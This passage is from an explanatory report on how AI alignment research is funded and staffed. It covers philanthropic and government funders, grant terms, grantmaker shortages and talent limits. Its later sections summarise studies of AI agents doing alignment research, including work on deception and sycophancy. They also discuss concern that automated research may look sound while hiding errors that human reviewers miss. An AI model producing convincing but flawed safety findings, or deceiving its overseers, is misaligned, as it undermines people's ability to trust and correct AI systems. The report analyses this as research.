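The last column alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. The Soviet influx is a real example. Output per person fell among Americans in Soviet-style subjects. The more likely cause was competition for jobs, but someone who saw only the publication figures might have thought that those subjects were running out of good problems.

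Longer training and larger teams do not establish that talent is the scarcer input either. The burden of knowledge would produce both, but a shortage of permanent posts would also lengthen training, and a grant system that favours big laboratories would also make teams larger.

The cause of a decline also doesn't determine the best remedy. In the last row of the table, harder problems explain the whole fall, but funding terms that let researchers use all of their potential would still raise the yield from 0.4 to 0.5. A funder could therefore have good reason to change its terms even if it correctly blames the decline on harder problems.

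Studies that compare scientists working at the same time under different funding terms, as the HHMI study does, avoid some of this confusion, because harder problems should affect both groups. They can show whether better terms would help now, but not whether bad terms caused the decline.

Harder problems can also make an unchanged funding system work worse. In the earlier example based on Manso's model, exploring was the better choice only if the scientist could tell by the end of the first period whether her idea had worked. If harder problems delay that answer, the safe line of research becomes the better choice.

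## How is alignment research funded, and who chooses its directions?

Most of the scientists discussed so far worked at universities and applied to a public agency or a charity for money. In alignment research, many people work for the companies that build the AI systems they study, and one philanthropic organisation has an unusually large influence over funding for everyone else. Governments and universities play a smaller role. Funders have published some of their terms, but no records comparable to the decades of applications that economists have used to study the NIH.

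### Where the money comes from

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all employ alignment researchers. None of them appears to publish what it spends on this work, how it chooses between research directions, or how long it will support one that isn't producing results. An employee doesn't have to apply for grants, and she may be able to study models that nobody outside the company has seen. But her managers can move her to another project at any time, so outsiders can't tell whether she has more freedom than someone on a grant.

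The largest philanthropic funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. It recommends grants mainly to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In May, one of its grantmakers, Luke Muehlhauser, forecast in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that Good Ventures would make about $1 billion in AI grants that year, and that dozens of other funders advised by Coefficient Giving would add more. These totals cover much more than alignment research, and neither source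 gives a separate figure for it.

Smaller philanthropic funders offer a wide range of terms. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* invited proposals from researchers worldwide for projects of one to three years, with one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to over $5 million. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme gives money, office space and computing power, and favours people who will work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hub. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Manifund, a platform whose regrantors (people who give away money on a donor's behalf) make their own decisions and can pay out within days. The bulletin also lists an older fund that gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000.

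The UK is unusually active among governments. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. Most public discussion of AISI concerns its testing of new AI models. When the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentioned that testing but didn't mention any money for alignment grants. AISI's main programme for alignment research is the Alignment Project, which is open to universities, non-profits and companies. AISI has also run smaller grant schemes, including a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to its *Grants* page.

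### A $160 million grant to a new organisation

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date went to an organisation about a month old. Resolution, a non-profit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, began in June 2026 and announced the $160 million grant in the second week of July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Neither Resolution nor Coefficient Giving has said how many years the money should last.

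Those conditions concern staff and equipment, not results, so an early scientific failure would not automatically cost Resolution the remaining $52 million. Resolution says it will either make progress towards alignment or find evidence of why alignment is hard, so a negative finding would still meet that aim. This is closer to the contract Manso recommends than most project grants are. But Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and it hasn't published how it will judge the work when the money runs out.

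Coefficient Giving mostly used its early grants to fund training programmes and new research centres, and left them free to try different approaches, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025). One of these grants, for $250,000 in 2019, went to a student side project that became MATS, now one of the field's main training programmes. The published terms don't make clear whether today's much larger grants allow the same freedom.

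Grant decisions have become very quick. Resolution had a confirmed grant six weeks after its first conversation. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman waited 12 days for an initial $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

Having so few decision-makers may help proposals that divide opinion. The unusual proposal in the earlier NIH example lost because one of its three reviewers was a critic. If only two of them, picked at random, had to approve it, it would have a one-in-three chance of avoiding the critic. But if a proposal does go to a critic, there is no panel to outvote them, and the applicant may have few other places to apply.

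### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners later brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which would average about £450,000 each if they received the full £27 million.

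That is a success rate of at most 7.5%, about half the rate for new R01-equivalent grants in 2015. Nearly all the rejections came at the first stage. Only about one in eight applicants reached the shortlist, and about 59% of those won funding. Reviewers had little information at the first stage. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants described the problem in up to 500 words, the expected outputs in another 500 and the budget in 200, and listed their five most relevant pieces of work. The timetable allowed one week between the closing date and the first decisions.

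AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether others could use what the research produced) and the team's ability to deliver. To pass the innovation test, a proposal had to offer more than incremental improvements. But AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that a proposal had to pass all five tests, so great originality couldn't make up for doubtful feasibility. AISI assessed feasibility at the first stage, whereas the European Research Council has dropped it from its own first stage. In the clarification document, AISI also warned career changers that they were less likely to win funding without evidence of having delivered work in the field.

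Shortlisted applicants then spent about three or four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor from AISI's staff. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the final versions, and a selection board made the decisions. The sponsors had also reviewed the first-stage applications, so AISI's researchers probably had more influence over the results than the independent panel did.

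AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it paid directly. It pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones. If a team can't finish a project, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back, unless the team has a good reason. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. AISI doesn't normally negotiate these terms, although its *How to apply* page notes that other coalition members may set their own.

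These terms are awkward for universities. A grant can pay a doctoral student for the length of a project, but AISI does not intend it to cover a four-year doctorate. Hiring a postdoctoral researcher also takes time, and AISI wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing. It told applicants who were worried about this that they could include recruitment in their timetables.

A short grant with no promise of renewal also discourages exploration in Manso's model, because a scientist can't count on a second period to use a discovery. Real researchers can take promising results to another funder, so the effect is probably weaker for them than in the model.

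Both successful and unsuccessful applicants had reason to expect another round. In February 2026, the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced that one was due to open, and AISI promised it for the summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still expected to run other academic grant programmes. Applicants who had revised rejected proposals for the new round would have had to find another funder.

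### How these terms compare with biomedicine

Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research is a better philanthropic example than Resolution's because its length is public. Redwood, a non-profit laboratory known for work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, will receive more than $70 million over two years. The table compares the terms of the Redwood grant and the Alignment Project with the R01 and HHMI terms described earlier.

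| | Redwood grant | Alignment Project grant | R01 | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 years | 6 to 24 months recommended; 4 to 6 if AISI pays directly | typically 3 to 5 years | 5 years for most |
| What the funder selects | an organisation | a described project and its team | a described project | a scientist |
| Renewal | terms not published | extra money possible but not guaranteed | new competitive application | lenient at first, stricter later |
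| Feedback | advice from grantmakers, with no published schedule | help for shortlisted applicants, then typically monthly calls; no individual comments for unsuccessful applicants | written comments | advice from an elite panel and annual meetings |

Neither alignment grant closely resembles an HHMI appointment. The Alignment Project grant is much like a short R01 with more supervision. Redwood has far more money than an HHMI investigator, but for less than half as long, and its leaders decide how to use it. A junior researcher at Redwood has only as much freedom as they give her, so giving an organisation flexible funding isn't the same as funding its scientists the way HHMI funds investigators.

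The short terms are partly deliberate, because Coefficient Giving thinks AI may transform the world within a few years and wants results before then. HHMI's investigators needed four or five years to pull ahead, which may be too long to wait if Coefficient Giving is right about timing. But if it's wrong, two-year grants could push researchers towards questions they can answer quickly.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

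Several people who work in alignment funding say that money is no longer the main constraint and that the field is short of people to find and assess grants. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work full-time for AI safety, though he says he has low confidence in the estimate and spent 20 minutes on it. If these people direct $1 billion a year in total, that averages roughly $17 million to $33 million each.

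Hazell spent two and a half years at Coefficient Giving and writes that he regularly saw apparently good proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them. Muehlhauser claims that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have directed usually remain unspent for another year. In its later update, Coefficient Giving also named staff time as its main constraint.

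All of these people had a reason to stress the shortage. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs at Coefficient Giving, which had just extended the deadline because too few people had applied, and the later update also invited readers to apply. Hazell was about to join another funder and wanted more people to consider the profession. They could still be right, and Hazell had seen the rejected proposals himself, but nobody outside Coefficient Giving can check how good those proposals were.

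One reader objected to Muehlhauser's post, pointing out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, hires temporary grantmakers who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving didn't just fund them. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation may want money from other sources, have received a grant recently, be waiting for staff to assess it, or have plans that are good but not good enough. Only some of these reasons involve a shortage of staff. Muehlhauser added that new recruits on his team would spend most of their time on planning and creating new organisations, which takes much longer than answering applications.

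Another reader estimated that the field had about 28 full-time workers per grantmaker, which didn't seem like many. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the estimate missed many researchers at companies and universities. She also thought the ratio was the wrong comparison, because grantmakers spend much of their time drawing in people who don't yet work in the field. A third objection was that an organisation that turns away qualified applicants is short of staff partly by choice. Muehlhauser says Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than it planned to. Outsiders can't easily tell whether suitable candidates are scarce or its hiring bar is very high.

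Despite the shortage, Coefficient Giving roughly tripled its spending in a year. It shortened its investigations, simplified approvals and made larger grants. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026.

Larger grants save staff time, but they also favour organisations that can absorb a lot of money. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If she has time for 20 investigations, her grants must average $1.5 million, so a $100,000 request from an unknown researcher is a poor use of her time. Limited staff time also restricts who can get grants from FAR.AI, a non-profit that funds academics and independent researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it has too few staff to consider anyone who hasn't been nominated by an established expert. An outsider with no contacts in the field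 therefore can't apply, however good her idea is. Coefficient Giving, under its former name, provided the programme's $12 million.

### The field's incumbents

Coefficient Giving is the most obvious incumbent funder. Ben Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated in early 2025 that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, and that many organisations relied on it for about 80% of their budgets. He also listed types of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting, including the work of groups linked to the rationalist community, an online movement that took up AI risk early. One of these groups was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the oldest organisations in alignment research. Todd's figures are out of date, but the Alignment Project's £27 million is less than a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit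 in 2026.

The argument for having more funders is partly a matter of probability. Suppose an unusual but good proposal has a 20% chance of convincing any one funder. With a single funder, its chance of getting money is 20%. With five funders who judge independently, it is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The gain from having five funders disappears if all five take advice from the same people. Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other donors, so an applicant can get fewer independent judgements than the number of donors suggests. Having more funders also makes it more likely that a bad proposal gets funded. A bad proposal with a 5% chance of fooling each funder has a 23% chance of fooling at least one of five who judge independently.

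Coefficient Giving has called for more independent donors, and has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outsiders are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next dollar spent on AI safety. The call is reassuring, but the estimate implies that Good Ventures leaves some very good work to others. When Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, asked Tuna about concentration and diversification, she replied that she and Moskovitz had always intended to share the research behind their grants with other donors. Shared research makes it easier for new donors to start giving, though it may also lead them to the same grantees.

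Hazell says some funders have firm preferences that rule out work a grantmaker thinks is good. He did not find this a serious problem himself, but knows colleagues who did.

Grantmakers also influence research before anyone applies. Coefficient Giving's call for technical research lists the areas it wants to support and suggests projects within them. AISI's *Our priority research areas* does something similar for the Alignment Project, although AISI accepted ideas from outside its list. In a passage Hazell quotes, Jake Mendel, who works on technical safety at Coefficient Giving, writes that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for instance by suggesting research agendas to promising scientists. Hazell describes changing a grant's length, asking an applicant to expand one part of a project and cut another, or making later payments depend on milestones. NIH study sections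 mostly score the proposals they receive, so an alignment grantmaker probably has more control over the direction of a field than a typical NIH reviewer.

Established research groups also gain influence over other people's work. Resolution's $108 million includes a small budget for grants to outside researchers, so a group with its own research agenda will now help choose which others get money. AI companies both employ and fund alignment researchers. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services belong to the same coalition. AISI let each funder score applications by its own criteria but has not published which funder chose which project. A company could use that power to avoid funding awkward research, though its knowledge of its own systems could also help it pick good projects.

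AI companies may influence alignment research most through pay. Resolution says it pays well above universities and most non-profits, but won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for bigger salary budgets. Through *Project Tailwind*, it is also looking for people to found new AI safety organisations, and particularly hopes to attract employees of AI companies. If this works, it will spread researchers across more employers, although those who leave a company may well keep working on the questions they studied there.

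### What nobody has measured

No published study has measured whether alignment funders penalise novel proposals, or whether leading researchers and companies keep outsiders away. Claims that concentrated funding narrows the field are based on one funder's share of the money and on particular groups that lost support, which they may have lost for good reasons.

There are also signs that a large open call can bring in outsiders. AISI explicitly invited people who were new to the subject, and its Alignment Project funded Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, two economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour. It also funded Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who want to make the training of AI systems more predictable. These awards don't show how many other newcomers didn't apply, or how AISI treated unusual ideas among the roughly 700 applications it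 rejected at the first stage.

Researchers could use AISI's files to score the novelty of every application and check whether novel ones were shortlisted less often, then follow the rejected applicants to see whether they found money elsewhere or gave up. But one round may not provide enough data. If they split 800 applications into equal halves by novelty, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 percentage points in the shortlisting rate. The European Research Council's penalty for novelty was only 3 points in the earlier conversion to a 10% baseline. Comparing the 60 winners with the 41 applicants who narrowly missed out would be even less precise. If about half of them went on to produce important work, the gap between the groups would have to be around 28 points for the same chance of detection.

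## Would better institutions or more talent do more for alignment research?

There are no direct measurements from alignment research, so the choice between new funding terms and new people has to rest on hiring reports, a few experiments and evidence from biomedicine. The case for better institutions depends on four claims all being true: able people are available who could do more important work than they do now; funders, employers or leading researchers steer them towards safe topics; better terms would redirect them; and the new work would arrive before AI systems become powerful enough for a failure of alignment to be catastrophic. If each claim had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only 24%.

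### Are able people available?

Most researchers seem to enter the field through fellowships, which give them a few months of supervised work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of what people in the field have written about hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a technical research fellowship in 2026. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

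A fellowship that takes 3 of every 100 applicants turns away more good people than it accepts if just 1 in 20 of the other 97 are as good. That seems likely, because reviewers have little time for each application and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. But many fellowships leave places empty, so either good applicants are scarcer than this estimate or the organisers set the bar too high. One reader of the review added that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe. If so, alignment research may be missing talented people from poorer countries, just as mathematics loses many talented Olympiad contestants from those countries.

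Organisations can't make much use of junior researchers if nobody has time to supervise them. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of senior researchers was holding organisations back. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Even organisations with money therefore tend to hire only people who need little supervision.

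Senior researchers are a limiting input, like the laboratory places in the earlier example. If 100 of them can each supervise four juniors, the field has room for 400 juniors. Another 1,000 fellowship graduates would add little, but ten more supervisors would make room for 40 more juniors.

This shortage is partly a talent problem, because experience takes years to acquire, and partly an institutional one. *Talent Constraints* points out that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, but that the field rewards research more than leadership, which may put people off management. MATS Research also found that internal rules about staff numbers stopped some larger organisations from growing, even though they had the capacity. Longer or more flexible grants would solve neither problem.

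The two reports agree partly because *Talent Constraints* relies heavily on material from MATS, which produced the other report. *Talent Constraints* also draws heavily on material from Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, and its author had spent only four months in the field. MATS Research, which raises money to train researchers, calls its own report a synthesis of impressions. *Talent Constraints* found no good estimate of the field's size more recent than 2023.

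### Does the field steer them to safe topics?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, claims in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most people in AI safety choose easy problems over the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. Wentworth mostly takes this for granted and expects many readers to disagree. In the post *PSA*, two people who work on AI safety claim more narrowly that few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans). They admit that the boundary of "directly" is debatable, and they don't say whether the field should do more of this work.

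Even if Wentworth is right about what people work on, funding terms may not be the reason. Some researchers choose tractable problems because they expect early AI systems to do much of the harder research, and they want those systems to be safe enough to trust.

The best evidence of steering comes from hiring. MATS Research found that technical organisations mostly want people who can quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda, although it thinks the field may gain more from people who set new ones. For now, then, a newcomer who needs a job has good reason to join an established agenda. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expect founders of new approaches to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

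Employers also give the most weight to references from colleagues they trust, which an outsider with an unusual idea is unlikely to have. Something similar may have happened in biomedicine, where outsiders seemed less likely to enter close-knit subfields after a star's death. But an employer that can't supervise new staff closely has good reason to want a reliable reference. Alignment research may well favour safe topics, but on this evidence employers are at least as likely a cause as grant terms.

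### Would different terms redirect them?

HHMI's investigators moved to new topics, but they had more money and expert advice as well as more freedom. Professors in Myers and Tham's survey barely changed their plans in response to realistic changes in a grant's size or length. Alignment research also differs from biomedicine, so HHMI's results may not carry over.

Grant terms don't affect people who work for AI companies. A funder can influence them only by persuading them to leave, and some alignment work exists only inside companies. An example is building safety methods into commercial AI systems without making the systems worse at other things. According to MATS Research, people can't learn to do this elsewhere, and companies rely heavily on their own engineers for it.

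A harder problem is that alignment researchers often can't tell whether an idea has worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Researchers who make AI more capable can usually measure what they want to improve. But alignment researchers can't safely test whether a very powerful system would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply.

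In the earlier example based on Manso's model, a scientist who couldn't soon tell whether her new line of research had worked was better off staying with the safe one. HHMI's reviewers also had to recognise major results before they could reward them. An alignment panel that couldn't recognise such results might reward whoever argued most persuasively.

Some alignment research does give clear answers, for example when a benchmark measures the failure a researcher wants to fix. HHMI's terms should carry over best to that kind of work, but critics like Wentworth think the field already does too much of it.

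The shortage of senior researchers would also make HHMI's advice hard to copy, since serving on review panels would leave them less time to supervise juniors. But newcomers to a young field have less to learn before they reach its frontier, so funders may find it quicker to attract established scientists from other subjects than to wait for juniors to become senior.

### Would the results come in time?

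HHMI's investigators took four or five years to pull ahead, probably in part because a single biology experiment can take months. Many alignment experiments take hours or days, so a researcher who changes direction may find out much sooner whether the new direction is promising.

Theoretical work may be no faster than biology, because it can depend on one person thinking about a problem for years. Hiring more people wouldn't necessarily speed it up, since four people can't always do four years of one person's work in a year.

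### Are exceptional researchers too few?

People who believe that talent limits alignment research often have in mind a few exceptional researchers, whom fellowships cannot produce in large numbers. An older post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, counted about 300 alignment researchers, compared with about 100,000 people working on machine-learning capabilities. Its author said that OpenAI wanted to hire more alignment researchers but there were few great ones.

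That count is out of date, but other writers have taken the argument further and say that alignment may be too hard for anyone alive. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* proposes making alignment researchers smarter and then asking them to solve the problem. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only sounds right, much as alchemists couldn't tell whether they knew how to make gold. In most sciences, failed experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but a failure with an AI that could wipe out humanity may leave no chance to try again.

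On their site, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look to people who can find the right answer from very little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity. They suggest that researchers somewhat more capable than Einstein might also notice when they were fooling themselves. They repeat the saying that science advances one funeral at a time but blame human limitations for this, so they expect more capable scientists to give up wrong theories sooner. The study of star scientists' deaths gives some reason to doubt this, because the stars who seemed to deter outsiders were among the most capable people in their subfields.

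Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to increase human intelligence, adds in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that good outcomes need more ideas than bad outcomes do. Someone who only wants to build a powerful AI can keep trying until something works, while someone who wants a safe one may have to succeed the first time. Extra brainpower should then increase safety more than danger. He accepts that some of the smarter people would work on making AI more capable, and replies that fixing this might also take more brainpower. But that doesn't show that a fix would come before those people had built something dangerous.

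The biggest weakness of the argument for enhancing human intelligence is timing. A reader of *New cause area*, a post that makes this argument, objected that an enhanced child born today would be at least 20 to 25 years from doing research. In *FAQ*, an advocate of reprogenetics (influencing the genes of future children) replies that today's AI systems got most of their abilities by copying humans. He sees no reason to be confident that the field already has most of the ideas needed to match general human intelligence. He also expects AI to do little to speed up the most important kinds of research.

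*If Anyone Builds It* concedes that enhanced researchers would need years or decades, and that the race to build superintelligence would have to stop first. Unless the race is likely to stop, enhancement isn't a realistic alternative to changing next year's grants. Funders can more easily compare new grant terms with the less radical proposal of recruiting exceptional people who already exist.

### Better terms or more people: an illustration

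Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and the best tenth of them do half of its best work. New terms raise the output of these 100 people by 96%, the HHMI study's preferred estimate for top-percentile papers. The field's best work then rises by

$$0.5 \times 96\% = 48\%$$

If the effect is only a quarter as large, or 24%, the field's best work rises by 12%.

The number of new researchers needed for the same gain depends on how good they are. In this example, each of the top 100 does nine times as much of the best work as each of the other 900.

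| Who the recruits are | Recruits needed for a 48% gain | Recruits needed for a 12% gain |
|---|---|---|
| All as good as the top tenth | 96 | 24 |
| The same mix as the existing field | 480 | 120 |
| None as good as the top tenth | 864 | 216 |

Recruiting 864 people looks unachievable if the field has supervisors for only a few hundred, even though fellowships produce more than 2,000 graduates a year. Finding 96 exceptional people would avoid much of that problem but would nearly double the number of such people in the field.

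Better terms also cost money. If every researcher costs the same and the new terms triple spending on the top 100, they add 20% to the field's budget. The same money would pay for 200 more researchers of the usual mix, who would raise the best work by 20%. So the new terms are the better choice only if they raise the top researchers' output by more than 40%. The HHMI study's preferred estimate is well above 40% and its unweighted estimate, 44%, is just above it, but a quarter of the preferred estimate would fall below it.

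The 48% figure assumes that the funder can identify the top tenth in advance, that its terms reach all of them, and that they don't gain at their colleagues' expense. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Changed assumption | Rise in the field's best work |
|---|---|
| Only half of the 100 people the funder picks belong to the top tenth | 27% |
| Half of the top tenth work for companies that keep their own terms | 24% |
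| Half of the extra work replaces work that colleagues would have done | 24% |

If all three assumptions failed together, the gain would be about 7%.

Other assumptions are harder to quantify. One is that HHMI's terms, rather than its choice of people, caused the gain. Another is that the same terms would work in alignment research, where success is harder to recognise. A third is that highly cited papers are a fair guide to progress on alignment. The comparison with hiring also assumes that output grows in proportion to the number of researchers, which would be false if there were too few supervisors or if recruits repeated one another's work.

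A delay would shrink the gain further. If new terms did nothing for four years and then had their full effect, the average gain would be 16% over six years and 29% over ten. New recruits also take time to become useful, unless they arrive with experience.

### What automated research does to the supply of talent

AI systems that do research might add to the supply of talent much faster than any fellowship. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that the field may need a lot of work done quickly, while human researchers are slow and few. The speaker's goal is AI that can safely replace top human experts in alignment research.

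In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of this work current AI systems can do. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and the researcher in most of the experiments was its Claude Opus 4.8 model. They chose ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write the code and train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could see one another's results.

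On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks but none on the third would score 0%, while one that achieved 40% on all three would score 40%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, math skills or ability to follow instructions.

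For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

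Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gives the agents an advantage. The human researchers submitted their ideas without being able to test and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct test of agents against human researchers.

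Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference to their performance, although all the agents had read the existing human literature. They mostly stuck to established approaches, which worked well because they could quickly check on the benchmarks whether a change had helped. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of the same one. When Chen and colleagues made them propose more novel methods, the resulting models did much better in a separate behavioural test for one failure and worse for another.

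Agents did much worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data a model receives. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results.

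The agents completed all the engineering without help, and the authors found their initial ideas reasonable. But the authors rejected both the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small and inconclusive experiments. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

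These agents had more money than they needed, could change direction freely and did not have to seek renewal, yet they still produced minor results, so more generous terms would not have helped. Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the kind of task probably explains much of the difference between their results.

Two papers are a small sample, though. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team saw nearly all the same problems when they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they plan further experiments with newer models, so the result may not hold for long.

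Bowkis and colleagues worry more about automated research that looks good but is wrong. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that human judges miss. Similar AI systems may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them wrong, the chance is at least 5%. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it applies to the kind of question on which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed.

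Other fields have the same difficulty in checking automated research, so AI companies have commercial reasons to solve it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives this as a reason for some optimism, but warns that a solution may come too late for alignment.

For now, automation adds far more labour for running experiments than for judging them. Suppose a researcher spends eight weeks of a project on coding and experiments, and two weeks on choosing the question and interpreting the results. If agents take over the coding and experiments completely, she can finish five projects in the time one used to take. Faster agents would then add nothing, but halving the remaining two weeks would double her output. The fivefold gain assumes that checking an agent's work takes no longer than checking her own, which may be optimistic.

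MATS Research's interviews suggest that this shift has begun. Senior engineers get more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code. Organisations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste, the ability to pick promising questions. But juniors develop that ability partly by doing routine work under supervision. If organisations stop hiring them, the field could end up with fewer senior researchers just as it needs them more.

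In the later stages of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, human researchers mainly evaluate AI-generated work and allocate resources, much as grant funders do. Like NIH study sections, they could struggle to tell unusual ideas from bad ones, and they would have far more work to review. Better ways of judging research might then do more for alignment than longer grants or more junior researchers.
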